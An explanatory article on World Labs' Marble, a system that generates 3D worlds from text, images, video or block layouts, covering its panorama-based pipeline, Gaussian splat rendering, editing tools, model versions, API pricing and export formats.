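# Marble, World Labs' product for generating 3D worlds

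## What Marble is and the ideas behind it

Marble is a commercial AI system that generates three-dimensional environments. It turns a written description, one or more pictures, a short video or a rough 3D layout into a scene that the user can move through in a web browser, edit, and download for use in other software. It is the first product of World Labs, a company that the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li started in early 2024 with Justin Johnson, Christoph Lassner and Ben Mildenhall. Marble has been open to the public since 12 November 2025. Li had earlier created ImageNet, a collection of more than 14 million labelled images that changed how researchers train and test image recognition.

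*Marble* (2025), World Labs' launch announcement, includes an example generated from a one-sentence prompt for "a detailed, lived-in hobbit kitchen filled with woven baskets and copper kettles" in pale-blue daylight. A viewer can explore the resulting room from many angles, but the prompt gives no floor plan and does not mention the ceiling or the wall behind the viewer, so Marble has to make them up. World Labs acknowledges this, and it is why Marble also accepts other inputs. Users can supply a picture of the back wall, or choose where the table stands by placing a box in Chisel, World Labs' tool for laying out a scene in rough 3D shapes before the AI adds detail.

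The user can export the finished kitchen as Gaussian splats, which are soft, semitransparent coloured blobs that together depict a 3D scene, or as a mesh, which is a surface built from triangles. Marble makes a detailed mesh for display and a coarse, usually invisible collider mesh that a physics engine uses to locate solid surfaces. It can also render a video along a camera path the user sets. Nothing in the kitchen moves. *Generated, Editable Virtual Spaces*, a DeepLearning.AI newsletter article, pointed out this limit soon after the launch. Some of the company's sample videos show moving smoke and flames, but Marble adds these when it enhances the exported video.

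*From Words to Worlds*, which Li published two days before the launch, gives the company's reason for building Marble. Li calls language models "wordsmiths in the dark" because they are fluent about the world but have no grounding in it. People park cars and catch keys using what Li calls spatial intelligence, a grasp of where things are and what happens when they move. According to the essay, the leading models of late 2025 rarely beat chance at estimating distance, orientation and size, and AI-generated videos often lost coherence after a few seconds. Li proposes building world models to address this, with Marble as "only our first step". These failures are a fair argument for working on space as well as text, but they support Marble less directly, since generating a convincing room is a different ability from judging distances in one.

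### World models: renderers, simulators and planners

A world model is an AI system that represents an environment well enough to generate, reconstruct or predict it. This definition is broad because people use the term loosely. In its essay *A Functional Taxonomy of World Models* (June 2026), World Labs complains that the same name covers a video model producing beautiful but physically impossible flames, a language model improvising a game, and a physics engine that simulates combustion properly. The essay traces the idea to Kenneth Craik, who proposed in 1943 that minds reason by running "small-scale models" of reality.

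The technical meaning comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a system learns by acting and seeing what happens. Its textbooks describe a loop in which an agent, such as a person, robot or program, takes an action that changes the state of the world. The state is the complete set of facts about the world at that moment, including every object, position, velocity and property. The agent never sees the state directly. It gets observations, such as the pixels in a camera image, and uses them to choose its next action. This set-up is formally called a partially observable Markov decision process. In the hobbit kitchen, the state would include the weight of each kettle and the contents of the closed cupboards, while an observation would be the view from the door.

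World Labs sorts world models by which piece of the loop they output:

- A renderer outputs observations, in the form of pixels for people to look at. What matters is that the pictures look right. Text-to-video systems belong here.
- A simulator outputs state, a representation of the world that people can measure and programs can compute with. Its geometry has to hold up when someone inspects it from an unexpected side, and architects, game developers and robot controllers all have uses for it.
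- A planner outputs actions. It takes an observation and a goal, and decides what a robot should do next.

World Labs describes Marble as its "first move" into simulation because it supplies collision meshes alongside the splats. It also says that Marble blurs the line between renderer and simulator, which seems more accurate. Marble does no planning, and it outputs only part of the state, namely where the surfaces are and what they look like. To find out what happens when a robot bumps the kitchen table, a user must load the mesh into a separate physics engine and specify the table's weight. Latent Space's *After LLMs*, a podcast interview with Li and Johnson from around the time of the launch, describes attaching physical properties to splats as a possible future step.

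Even the geometry needs checking. The same World Labs essay warns that AI-generated shapes can look correct while intersecting themselves or having the wrong scale, which will make a physics engine produce nonsensical results. A person viewing the kitchen would probably never notice a table leg that sinks two centimetres into the floor, but the error might affect a simulated robot.

Marble fits some other definitions of a world model less well. Li's essay says a world model should be generative, accept many kinds of input, and be interactive, meaning that given an action it outputs the next state of the world. Marble has the first two capabilities, and World Labs' launch announcement lists interactivity as still to come. Google DeepMind's definition is stricter still. In *Genie 3*, Parker-Holder and Fruchter (2025) write that a world model lets agents predict how an environment will evolve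 and how their actions will affect it, and Marble predicts neither. *Simulating the Visual World with Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a survey of how video generators are turning into world models, grades systems by faithfulness, interactiveness and planning. Marble's strengths would be almost entirely in faithfulness.

Calling Marble a "world model" still isn't wrong, given how unsettled the field is. In TWIML AI's September 2026 podcast episode *World Models and the Future of Spatial AI with Justin Johnson*, Johnson discusses why nobody yet has an established recipe for building these systems. For the reasons above, though, a result about "world models" in general may not apply to Marble.

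### Stored worlds and worlds made frame by frame

Marble differs most from its better-known rivals in producing a persistent world, a 3D environment stored as a fixed file, which looks the same each time a viewer returns to a spot. The main alternative is frame-by-frame generation, in which the system produces each new image as the user moves and stores no 3D scene. SiliconANGLE's *World Labs launches Marble, a commercial world model* (2025), published on launch day, noted that most competitors and an earlier World Labs model, unlike Marble, generated their worlds on the fly.

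Genie 3, which Google DeepMind announced in August 2025, is the best-known example of the frame-by-frame approach. It generates a world from a text prompt, which the user can navigate at 24 frames per second and a resolution of 720p. Parker-Holder and Fruchter reported that these worlds stay largely consistent for several minutes, with a visual memory reaching back about one minute. They explained that consistency is hard because each frame depends on the ones before it, so small errors pile up. They added that if the user walks back to a place seen a minute ago, the model has to find the relevant information in a growing history several times a second. Oasis, a Minecraft-like world from the startups Decart and Etched, was much less consistent. Players who turned round might find themselves somewhere else entirely, according to The Decoder's *AI startup creates walkable 3D worlds from single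 photos, with limitations*. Google opened Genie 3 to its AI Ultra subscribers in the United States on 29 January 2026, according to Starling Lab (2026).

World Labs has also built a system of this type, the Real-Time Frame Model, which it presented in *RTFM* in October 2025, a month before Marble's general release. RTFM takes one or more images of a scene and generates images from new viewpoints, running on a single Nvidia H100 data-centre chip. It doesn't build an explicit 3D model. Its neural network learned from large amounts of video how a scene, including its reflections and shadows, looks when the camera moves.

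World Labs claims persistence for RTFM as well. Each frame RTFM generates has a camera pose, the position and direction of the camera in 3D space. When the user moves, RTFM retrieves the stored frames with nearby poses and uses those as context, instead of everything the user has seen. World Labs says that the world "will never be forgotten" as a result. This is an improvement on a memory that runs out, but the network still has to redraw the kitchen each time the viewer comes back, and how closely it matches the earlier view depends on how well the network redraws it. With a splat file, the kitchen matches automatically because the blobs are still where they were.

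The two approaches also differ in when they do most of their computing. World Labs calculated that a naive frame-by-frame system would need to produce over 100,000 tokens (the units of data such models process) a second for 4K video at 60 frames per second, and that keeping an hour of that video in context would mean attending to well over 100 million tokens. Marble does its heavy computing once, when it generates the world. After that, as World Labs' *Generating Bigger and Better Worlds* (2025) stresses, a user can explore the world in a browser at no further charge.

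Parker-Holder and Fruchter make a good case for generating worlds frame by frame, as Genie 3 does. They argue that this makes its worlds "far more dynamic and rich" than splat scenes. A user can type an instruction during a visit to change the weather or add a character, which isn't possible in a Marble file.

Researchers outside these companies tend to see the choice between explicit 3D scenes and video models as a matter of purpose. *World Models* (2026), a broad survey of the field, describes work on explicit 3D scenes as complementary to video models like Genie. *Code World Model* (2026) finds explicit geometry valuable where a task calls for exploration, consistency between viewpoints, or use in other graphics software. However, the system it proposes builds a crude 3D layout only to guide a video model, which then generates the final images. On this evidence, a stored scene suits a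 film crew that needs to return to the same camera angle, but is a poor fit for anyone who wants the world to react.

### How a computer stores a 3D scene

Several formats come up repeatedly in any account of Marble, and they differ in how much of a scene they hold.

A panorama is a single image covering the full 360-degree view from one point. It is usually stored as an equirectangular image, which flattens the view into a rectangle much as a world map flattens the globe. Scenario, a platform that offers Marble to its customers, specifies this format in its documentation. A viewer can turn in any direction within a panorama but can't take a step, because the image doesn't show what is hidden behind objects in the scene.

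A depth map adds some of the missing information by recording the distance from the camera to the surface at each pixel. Software can combine it with the camera pose to place every pixel of a photograph at a point in space, producing a cloud of coloured points. The cloud covers only the surfaces that the camera saw, so a viewer who steps to the left might see a gap behind a chair. World Labs claimed in its September 2025 preview that its worlds are more complete and let users look behind what the input picture shows. The model generates those hidden areas, so they may differ from the real scene.

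Meshes have been the standard 3D format in games and film for decades. A mesh file explicitly lists surfaces as triangles, which graphics chips draw very quickly. A plain wall needs only a couple of triangles, but a woven basket needs a great many, and any strand left out of the mesh will look painted on.

Gaussian splats represent a scene without using surfaces. *3D Gaussian Splatting for Real-Time Radiance Field Rendering* (Kerbl, Kopanas et al., 2023) introduced the version that Marble and many other systems now use. Each splat has a position, an opacity, a colour that can vary with the viewing direction, and a covariance matrix, a set of numbers that give its size, stretch and tilt. A long, thin splat can represent part of a chair leg, and a flat one can represent a patch of plaster. The scenes in the paper each used one to five million splats.

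Two of Marble's makers contributed to the ideas behind Gaussian splatting. Mildenhall was lead author of the 2020 paper on neural radiance fields, an earlier method that stores a scene inside a neural network. It blends colour along each line of sight using the same mathematics, but much more slowly. Kerbl and colleagues credit Pulsar, a fast sphere renderer that Lassner co-wrote, as an inspiration for their own renderer.

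To draw a splat scene from a given camera pose, a program works through a few steps, which *LLM-Powered Code Analysis and Optimization for Gaussian Splatting Kernels* (2025) sets out. It selects the splats that the camera can see and projects each one onto the flat image. It divides the image into tiles of 16 by 16 pixels and sorts the splats in each tile by depth. Then it computes every pixel by blending the splats that cover it, from front to back:

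C = Σ c_i α_i Π_{j<i} (1 − α_j)

C is the final colour of the pixel, c_i is the colour of the i-th splat counting from the camera, and α_i is that splat's opacity at this pixel. The product at the end is the share of light that gets past all the nearer splats. Suppose three splats cover a pixel, with opacities of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.9.

| Splat | Opacity | Share that the nearer splats let through | Weight in the final colour |
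|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest | 0.6 | 1 | 0.6 |
| Middle | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 |
| Farthest | 0.9 | 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 | 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18 |

The weights add up to 0.98, and the remaining 0.02 goes to whatever lies behind the splats. The farthest splat is almost solid, yet it contributes the least. If the viewer walks round to the other side, the order reverses and the weights become 0.9, 0.05 and 0.03, so the same three splats give a very different colour. The program therefore has to sort the splats again as the camera moves.

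The α in the formula is a splat's stored opacity multiplied by a bell-shaped falloff, exp(−½ xᵀΣ⁻¹x), where x is the offset from the splat's centre and Σ is its covariance. A splat with a stored opacity of 0.6 therefore has an α of 0.6 at its centre and about 0.36 one standard deviation away. The soft edges let millions of splats blend into a smooth picture, but they also leave no definite point where an object such as a table begins, which is why Marble also supplies a collider mesh.

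Marble differs from the 2023 method in where its splats come from. Kerbl and colleagues started with many photographs of a real place and adjusted the splats until the rendered images matched them. Marble can produce the same kind of file from one sentence, and there is no real hobbit kitchen to check the result against. A sharp, stable splat scene is good evidence about a place if the splats were fitted to a thorough set of photographs of it, but it is no evidence if they were generated from a prompt.

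### From demonstration to product

World Labs first showed this kind of generation on 2 December 2024 in *Generating Worlds*, a set of scenes that visitors could enter in a browser. Each scene was generated from a single image, such as Edward Hopper's painting *Nighthawks*. Entrepreneur's *‘Something Previously Impossible’* quotes the company as saying that it works in 3D because this "improves control and consistency". The Decoder reported that users could move only a few virtual metres before hitting an invisible barrier, and that objects sometimes merged. People outside the company could not yet generate scenes from their own images.

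World Labs opened a limited preview of Marble on 16 September 2025. Users could generate a world from an image or a text prompt, stay in it as long as they liked, and export it as splats. The company promised "no morphing, no inconsistency" but said the model was built for environments, not for single subjects such as an animal. The general release on 12 November added video, multiple images and 3D layouts as inputs, as well as mesh export and editing tools.

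On 21 January 2026 World Labs launched the World API, which lets other software request Marble worlds. World Labs' *Announcing the World API* (2026) names early users in film, architecture and robotics, including Escape.ai, which turns scenes from 2D films into places viewers can walk around. According to World Labs' *Release notes* (2026), the company released Marble 1.1 on 2 April, along with a Plus version for larger worlds, and renamed the original model Marble 1.0. World Labs' *Research & Insights*, its dated list of announcements, shows that the company unveiled a successor to Marble, called Atlas, on 1 September 2026 and released it on 12 November. It also shows that, between those dates, World Labs announced it was joining the chipmaker AMD.

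## How a prompt becomes a 3D world

World Labs explains at length how to use Marble, but it does not appear to have published a technical paper on how the model works. It did not describe the neural network or its training data at launch, and its documentation index lists user guides and API pages but no paper. Readers have to infer how the system works from those guides, the price list and the World API specification.

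Marble first makes a 360-degree panorama from the prompt, then builds the 3D world from that image.

### The panorama in the middle

An early clue came from the prices in skills.sh's *World Labs Marble API Integration*, a third-party guide to the early API. World Labs charges for generation and editing in credits. On the full model, a world cost 1,500 credits if the user supplied a panorama and 1,580 if the user supplied text or an ordinary image. On the draft model, the prices were 150 and 230.

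The surcharge is 80 credits for both models, even though the full model costs ten times as much as the draft. This suggests that the surcharge covers a separate job that runs before either model starts and that a user with a panorama can skip. If text and ordinary images instead made the whole job harder, the surcharge on the draft model should be only about 8 credits. Agent Skills' *World Labs Single Image Input*, another third-party guide, states the separate-job explanation directly.

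World Labs' *Pricing* page confirms that the API needs a panorama to convert into a 3D world, and generates one if the user hasn't provided it. World Labs bills the two jobs separately, at 80 credits for a panorama from text or a single image and 1,500 for the world, which matches the third-party figures. World Labs was still describing the same process in November 2026. It also tells developers that the API returns the panorama with every finished world. The web app seems to work the same way, since World Labs' *Create & edit* guide takes users through a panorama, an optional edit, a quick draft and the final world, in that order.

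How Marble turns the panorama into the finished splats is undocumented. Academic systems that take a similar route estimate each pixel's distance, use those distances to lift the panorama into 3D, and then fill the gaps that open behind objects when the viewpoint moves. Marble may do something similar, but World Labs has not said so. Scenario's *Marble by World Labs* (2026), a guide from a platform that resells Marble, describes a model that reconstructs an environment with colour and lighting "baked into millions of tiny splats", but it doesn't mention the panorama or explain how the splats are made.

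The panorama helps explain why some parts of a world look worse than others. skills.sh recommends uploading panoramas 2,560 pixels wide, or about seven pixels per degree. A painting one metre wide and two metres from the camera spans 28 degrees, or about 200 pixels. At ten metres, it spans less than 6 degrees, or about 41 pixels, and Marble has to invent any detail those pixels don't capture. World Labs acknowledges that the far corner of a room, or the back of a table, may be less crisp than the room's centre. This is what one would expect from a world built outwards from a single viewpoint, though there may be other causes.

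### What each kind of prompt contributes

All the inputs lead to a panorama, but they differ in how much of it the user determines.

Of the inputs Marble accepts, a text prompt determines the least about the world. By default, Marble first rewrites the prompt, which developers call recaptioning. Scenario finds that this usually helps but can pull a very short prompt away from what the user meant, and it offers a setting to turn the rewriting off. World Labs' *World generation examples* shows that the API then generates a panorama and builds the world from it. Scenario advises users to describe materials, lighting and landmarks. Camera directions add nothing because the output is a 3D world rather than a single shot.

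A single image fixes one part of the panorama, and Marble generates the rest. A photograph with a field of view 90 degrees wide and 60 degrees high covers only about 12% of the full sphere around the camera. The user can add a text prompt to guide the other 88%, and if they don't, the API writes its own caption for the picture, according to API Evangelist's *World Labs Marble API*, an independent profile of the interface.

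World Labs' *Image prompt tips* for Marble recommend sharp images of at least 1,024 by 1,024 pixels that show floors, walls or the ground. Close-ups, logos and abstract art work badly because they contain little information about the surrounding space. World Labs warns that the model does not yet support people and animals well. It also tells users to crop off any border, which could appear in the 3D world as a flat patch.

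Marble offers two ways to use several images to set different parts of the panorama, each suited to a different purpose. With direction control, the user uploads up to four images and labels each one front, back, left or right. In the API, each image has an azimuth, its angle around the horizon, so an image at 0 degrees is opposite one at 180. The images need not overlap or even show the same place, because Marble generates whatever lies between them. World Labs recommends direction control for joining different environments creatively. For example, a user could put the hobbit kitchen in front of the viewer and a spaceship corridor behind.

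Auto Layout is for copying a real space. It takes up to eight images, and Marble works out how they fit together. The images must all show the same space and have the same shape and resolution, and World Labs recommends that they overlap somewhat. Scenario warns that unrelated images won't merge into a coherent world. This seems to contradict the advice about direction control, probably because Scenario's settings don't include directions, so its customers get something closer to Auto Layout.

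A video works similarly but takes less planning. The user records a static space, ideally while turning in a full circle, and uploads a clip of up to 100 megabytes. skills.sh lists a 30-second limit. Playbooks' *world-labs-pano-video*, a third-party set of instructions for AI coding assistants, advises against zooming, panning back and forth, changing the camera's height or filming anything that moves.

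Uploading a panorama gives the user the most control over the layout, and Marble goes straight to building the world. By default, the API checks whether an image looks like a valid panorama. The user can override this check, for example, for a banner or collage with the standard 2:1 shape of a panorama. Marble accepts only one panorama per world and doesn't combine it with other images or a video.

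The table below combines World Labs' prices with its estimates of how long each panorama takes to make. The totals are for standard-size worlds.

| Input | Time to make the panorama | Credits for the panorama | Total for a full world | Total for a draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | About 30 seconds | 80 | 1,580 | 230 |
| One ordinary image | About 30 seconds | 80 | 1,580 | 230 |
| Several images | About 2 minutes | 100 | 1,600 | 250 |
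| Video | About 2 minutes | 100 | 1,600 | 250 |
| Panorama | None | 0 | 1,500 | 150 |

It is unclear whether Marble still uses the original photographs once the panorama exists. A panorama shows the view from a single point, so it cannot show both the front and the back of a table that a user photographed from opposite sides of a room. If Marble builds the world from the panorama alone, it has to make up one of those surfaces, even though the user photographed both.

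World Labs' price list describes world generation as "from pano", which suggests that Marble builds the world from a panorama. The advice on Auto Layout also suggests this, since World Labs says the feature works best with pictures taken close together but facing different directions, as a photographer would shoot a panorama. On the other hand, World Labs tells users with open-plan rooms to shoot from a few overlapping vantage points, and its *Video prompt tips* recommend video because several perspectives convey depth better than a single image. Neither piece of advice settles the question, because extra viewpoints could help Marble produce a more accurate panorama without being used afterwards.

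Marble generates plausible content for places that no camera captured, including those behind closed doors, around solid walls and up staircases. World Labs warns that this content won't match the real floor plan. A world made from eight photos of a flat may therefore mix real rooms with invented ones, and the file has no obvious marking to show a visitor which is which.

### Chisel: layout from blocks, appearance from words

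Chisel, the tool for laying out a scene in rough 3D shapes, is meant for exact placement, such as putting a table one metre from the wall, which the other inputs don't allow. In World Labs' *Chisel basics*, the user draws the walls of a room, sets their height and cuts doorways. The user can then add simple shapes or import existing 3D models as GLB or FBX files. Next, the user places a "panorama camera" at the point from which Marble should generate the view, types a description such as "modern kitchen" and presses Generate.

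World Labs describes Chisel as a way to separate structure from style. The user places blocks to set the layout and writes a text prompt to set the appearance. The company's example prompts describe a modern art museum with wooden flooring, colourful paintings and curving sculptures, and a Scandinavian guesthouse bedroom with views of glaciers. Changing the prompt but keeping the blocks gives the same building a different look. Marble also restyles imported objects, so a designer who imports an accurate model of a particular chair may find that the chair looks different in the generated world.

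World Labs' *Depth to RGB* page describes a World API function that shows how such a separation can work. The function takes a depth panorama and a text prompt, and returns a colour panorama. A depth panorama is a depth map that covers every direction. To make one from a block layout, a program measures the distance from the panorama camera to the nearest block or wall in each direction. The API combines these distances with the colours and materials described in the prompt to produce an ordinary panorama, which the developer can then submit to be made into a world at the usual 1,500 credits.

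Chisel itself very likely works this way. World Labs' time estimates include about 30 seconds for creating a panorama from a 3D structure, so the app certainly produces a panorama from the blocks. The company's sample code for Depth to RGB also uses the name "web-chisel-depth-png". But World Labs doesn't say that the app runs the same function, so that part is an inference.

If the inference is right, Chisel has a limit that its instructions don't mention. A depth panorama records only the nearest surface in each direction, so if a pillar hides a box from the panorama camera, Marble would get no information about the box. Camera placement would therefore affect the result almost as much as furniture placement.

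It is also unclear how closely Marble follows the visible blocks. World Labs launched Chisel for users who need to control the "exact sizes and positions of objects", but its page on Depth to RGB says in one passage that the generated textures "match" the geometry and in another that they "loosely adhere" to it. It seems safer to plan around the looser wording. A doorway that is off by ten centimetres would be a problem for an architect checking whether a wheelchair fits through it, though not for an artist sketching a museum.

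### Editing, expanding and combining worlds

Most changes to a Marble world are changes to its panorama. World Labs' *Pano edit* guide describes an editor where the user can outline an area and type an instruction, such as replacing a wooden fence with an ivy-covered stone wall. The user can also add reference pictures to show what they want. Marble produces a new panorama in about 20 seconds and keeps the old one. The user can edit only one area at a time, and the surroundings may change slightly as the new part blends in. Edits can also be much larger, as in a World Labs launch example that turned the entire back wall of a room into a stage and replaced the tables with benches facing it.

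An edited panorama is still a flat image, so the user has to generate a world from it to see the change in 3D. World Labs' *Subscriptions & billing* page gives a sample calculation for a world made from several images, edited twice and expanded once. The total is 3,900 credits, made up of 100 for the images, 1,500 for generating the world, 300 for the two edits and 2,000 for the expansion. There is only one charge for generating the world, apparently because the user finishes editing first. Someone who edits after seeing the final world would probably pay another 1,500 credits.

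World Labs raised the price of an edit from 50 to 150 credits in December 2025, when it moved to what it called the latest high-quality model version, but it didn't name the model. The guides mark the "Apply edit" button with a banana, which may refer to Nano Banana, the popular name for Google's image-editing model. World Labs' *Subprocessors* (2025), a list of outside companies that handle users' content, includes Google as a supplier of machine learning and other services. This is weak evidence that Marble uses Google's model, but using an outside model here would make sense because editing a panorama is a 2D task.

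Marble can also make variations, which are alternative versions of a world that keep its main elements and style. World Labs says little about how this works. Variations are useful when a user likes the general idea of a world but has no specific edit in mind.

Expand adds new 3D content to a finished world. The user moves to the edge of the scene, or to a blurry region, and presses a button. About five minutes later, Marble returns a larger version whose new areas should match the old ones in style, lighting and scale. World Labs suggests using Expand to add a pantry to a kitchen or a bathroom to a bedroom. It can also clean up areas that were blurry or broken in the original world.

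An expansion costs 2,000 credits, which is more than the original world. World Labs allows one expansion per world, so a user who wants to grow a room in two directions has to make two separate expansions of the original and stitch the results together. Marble can't expand a world upwards or downwards. World Labs' guide suggests using Expand to add floors to a building, but rules out vertical expansion a few lines later. Expand also doesn't work on worlds from Marble 1.1 Plus, the version for larger scenes.

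Compose lets the user bring several finished worlds into one space and arrange them by hand, as World Labs did to build a long train. It generates nothing new. Since January 2026, users have also been able to import meshes. For a house with separate rooms, World Labs recommends generating each room on its own and then using Compose to put them side by side. A five-room house made from text prompts would cost 7,900 credits to generate, and the user would have to line up the doorways. Compose gives more control over a large layout than Expand does, but the user has to do more of the work of fitting the parts together.

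### Choosing between the four versions

The web app and the API offer four versions of Marble. The versions take the same inputs but differ in world size, generation time and price, according to World Labs' *Models* page and time estimates.

| Version | Intended use | Size of world | Time to build from a panorama | Credits to build from a panorama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 Draft | Testing ideas | Standard | About 20 seconds | 150 |
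| 1.0 | Continuing older projects | Standard | About 5 minutes | 1,500 |
| 1.1 | Most new worlds | Standard | About 5 minutes | 1,500 |
| 1.1 Plus | Large worlds | Grows to suit the scene | Longer than 1.1, according to Scenario | 1,500 to 3,000 |

Scenario tells its customers to allow about a minute for a draft, three times World Labs' figure. The estimates differ because World Labs' figure of about 20 seconds doesn't include making the panorama, which takes about another 30.

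The change from 1.0 to 1.1 was mainly in image quality. Zuo's *Marble 1.1*, a post on the product-listing site Product Hunt, lists better lighting, sharper contrast and fewer visual artefacts. World Labs kept the price the same. It now recommends 1.1 to newcomers and calls 1.0 a legacy model.

Marble 1.1 Plus automatically extends a world when the scene calls for more space. Earlier versions generated every world within a fixed footprint, as Rubloff explained in *World Labs Releases Marble 1.1 and Marble 1.1 Plus*, an article on the trade news site Radiancefields.com. At first World Labs described the extra space as up to five "dynamic cubes" at 300 credits each. It has since dropped the cubes from its description and quotes a variable charge of up to 1,500 credits, the same maximum. It hasn't said how many metres a cube measures, so users can't work out in advance how much space the extra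 credits will buy.

World Labs has published what API customers paid for Plus worlds up to 25 June 2026, at a rate of $1 per 1,250 credits. For every type of input, the median price was the minimum ($1.264 for a world from text, for example), so at least half of the requests incurred no extra charge. Yet for every input except text, at least a quarter of the requests cost the maximum, which is $2.464 for a world from an ordinary image. Plus therefore seems to give many scenes no extra space and many others the maximum. World Labs says that Plus uses more credits for outdoor scenes and larger indoor ones, which would fit this pattern. Customers can't set the size directly.

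A cheap draft is only useful if it resembles the final world. Scenario claims that the same prompt and seed (a number that fixes the random choices in the generation) reproduce "the same world" on every version it offers, with more detail on the better ones. Its evidence is a picture of a science-fiction hangar that it ran through three versions with one seed. The claim is plausible for the general layout, because if two versions start from the same panorama, everything visible in it should end up in roughly the same place. The areas behind objects may differ, because each version has to generate those itself. Users of the web app can keep the layout more directly by making the draft and the final world from the same saved panorama.

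### Requesting worlds through the API

A developer who uses the World API sends a prompt and receives an identification number for the job. The developer's software then checks the server every few seconds to see whether the job has finished. After about five minutes, the server returns links to the splats, a collider mesh, the panorama and a thumbnail. The API uses separate credits from the web app.

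API Evangelist counts nine operations in the API, which let software upload files, generate worlds, and list, export or delete them. The nine include Depth to RGB but not Expand or Compose, so a company that builds Marble into its own product can't simply offer those two tools to its customers. It can still edit a panorama with other software and submit the result.

The API also limits how quickly a customer can start new worlds. In June 2026 World Labs allowed about six starts a minute. It later cut this to about three a minute and 60 an hour, with higher limits for approved accounts, according to its *Rate limits* page. At the default rate, a robotics group would need about 17 hours and $1,264 to generate 1,000 different rooms from text prompts.

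World Labs screens what users submit. It lists OpenAI and Amazon's cloud division, AWS, as outside suppliers of automated content moderation, and its API rejects prompts that break the content policy. The error message doesn't give the exact cause, so a developer may not know at first whether the problem is the content or a badly formatted request.

### A kitchen from start to finish

For example, suppose a user enters the one-sentence hobbit kitchen prompt from World Labs' launch in the web app, with advanced editing switched on. The panorama looks good, but the wall behind the viewer is bare, so the user selects it and asks for a stone hearth. In a draft, the table blocks the doorway, so the user goes back to the panorama, removes the table, and generates the final world with Marble 1.1. Once inside, the user decides to add a pantry beyond the door.

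| Step | Time | Credits | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panorama from text | 30 seconds | 80 | 80 |
| Edit: add a hearth | 20 seconds | 150 | 230 |
| Draft | 20 seconds | 150 | 380 |
| Edit: remove the table | 20 seconds | 150 | 530 |
| Final world | 5 minutes | 1,500 | 2,030 |
| Expand: add a pantry | 5 minutes | 2,000 | 4,030 |

The computing takes about eleven and a half minutes, not counting the time the user spends looking around and deciding. The edits and the draft add 450 credits to the 1,580 that the kitchen would have cost without them, which is good value if they save the user from generating the full world a second time. The pantry is the expensive part. Marble 1.1 Plus might have produced a larger kitchen for at most 1,500 extra credits, but the user couldn't have told it to put the additional space behind the door, and couldn't have expanded the world afterwards.

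World Labs' documentation is a good source for figures like these and for what Marble's tools can't do, because customers would soon notice a wrong price and a company has little reason to invent restrictions on its own product. It is much less reliable on quality. World Labs advertises "improved quality" for Marble 1.1 without publishing test scores, failure rates or the number of attempts behind its sample worlds. Scenario also earns money from Marble, but it warns that small lettering tends to come out as letter-like shapes that nobody can read. The user making the hobbit kitchen can know in advance that it will cost 2,030 credits without the pantry, but has to generate it to find out whether the copper kettles look like copper from across the room.

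## The files Marble produces and how they are displayed

Users can export a finished Marble world as splats, a mesh, a panorama or a video. World Labs considers the splats the highest-quality version. According to World Labs' *Exporting from Marble*, free accounts can generate worlds but not export them. The Standard plan includes exports of splats, panoramas and collider meshes, and the Pro plan adds high-quality meshes and commercial rights.

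### File types and sizes

The table combines World Labs' export specifications with the sizes and waiting times in its *Mesh export* guide. The splat file sizes are estimates, explained below.

| File | Contents | Approximate size | Extra wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Splats | 2 million splats | Up to 50 MB as SPZ, 460 MB as PLY | Little or none |
| Low-resolution splats | 500,000 splats | Up to 12 MB as SPZ, 115 MB as PLY | Little or none |
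| Collider mesh (GLB) | 100,000 to 200,000 triangles | 3 to 4 MB | None |
| High-quality mesh with textures (GLB) | 600,000 triangles | 100 to 200 MB | Up to an hour |
| High-quality mesh with vertex colours (GLB) | 1 million triangles | Not stated | Up to an hour |
| Panorama (PNG) | 2,560 by 1,280 pixels | Not stated | None |

PLY and SPZ files hold the same kind of splats. PLY stores every number at full precision without compression, and more programs can open it. SPZ is an open-source format from the company Niantic that rounds the numbers and compresses them. PlayCanvas' *Splat File Formats*, a guide from the makers of a browser game engine, puts SPZ files at roughly a tenth the size of PLY files. World Labs' *Streaming 3DGS worlds on the web* (2026) gives a similar ratio, with 10 million splats with full colour data taking up to 2.3 GB as PLY and 200 to 250 MB as SPZ. The table scales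 these sizes down to Marble's splat counts.

Marble's PLY files may be much smaller than that maximum. World Labs' guide to the game engine Unity reproduces an error message posted by a customer who was trying to load a world, and it gives the size of each splat as 68 bytes. That is enough for 17 numbers, the usual layout for splats with one fixed colour. Splats whose colour changes with the viewing direction need more than three times as much. If this customer's file was typical, a full Marble world takes about 136 MB as PLY, and highlights on shiny objects don't move as the viewer walks past.

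World Labs says it has optimised the low-resolution files to look as much like the full ones as possible. Developers who use the World API can export even smaller PLY files, with 150,000 or 100,000 splats, according to World Labs' *Export a world* page.

### Coordinates and real-world scale

Early users of Marble often found that worlds appeared upside down in other software. A 3D file records each point as three numbers, but programs differ in which way the axes run. In the OpenCV convention, common in computer vision, y points down and z points away from the camera. In OpenGL, which many graphics programs follow, y points up and z points towards the camera.

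Marble originally exported worlds in OpenCV coordinates. World Labs switched both splats and meshes to OpenGL on 11 December 2025, and users have been able to choose between the two systems since 1 January 2026. Users can convert an older file to OpenGL by rotating it half a turn about the x-axis, which reverses the signs of y and z. World Labs' export specifications still list OpenCV as the default, which contradicts its release notes, so users may want to look at a file before rotating it.

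The January update also scaled exported worlds roughly to real-world units and placed them on the ground. Rubloff, in *World Labs Releases Marble Update*, expected this to reduce manual adjustment, especially in robot simulation and virtual reality. However, World Labs does not appear to have published an error margin for the scale. If a kitchen comes out 10% too large, a 90-centimetre doorway becomes 99 centimetres wide, and a robot that fits through it in simulation may not fit through the real one.

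### Why splats look real but are hard to change

Splats have soft edges that blend together, so they suit fuzzy and intricate things such as wicker and leaves. The colours of Marble's splats already include light and shadow, so the display program doesn't have to calculate how daylight bounces around a kitchen, which takes a lot of computation in a conventional game engine.

This makes the kitchen hard to relight. The shadow under the table is a patch of darker brown splats on the floor, and if a designer moves the sun to another window, the patch stays dark. To relight the floor properly, a program would need to know its colour without the shadow and which way its surface faces. An ordinary splat file doesn't include that information, so relighting tools have to estimate it.

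To handle collisions, developers usually overlay an invisible collider mesh on the visible splats, but this doesn't always work at first. A Unity user reported on World Labs' forum that objects fell through the floor even with the mesh in place, and the discussion ended without a full answer.

Moving a single object is harder still, because the file doesn't record which splats belong to the kettle and which to the shelf, and some splats at the boundary may cover a bit of both. An artist may find a hole behind the kettle after selecting it by hand and moving it. To make a character walk, an artist would normally attach its surface to a skeleton of movable bones. Spark's *New Features in 2.0* lists experimental support for doing this with splats, but someone would still have to assign every splat to a bone.

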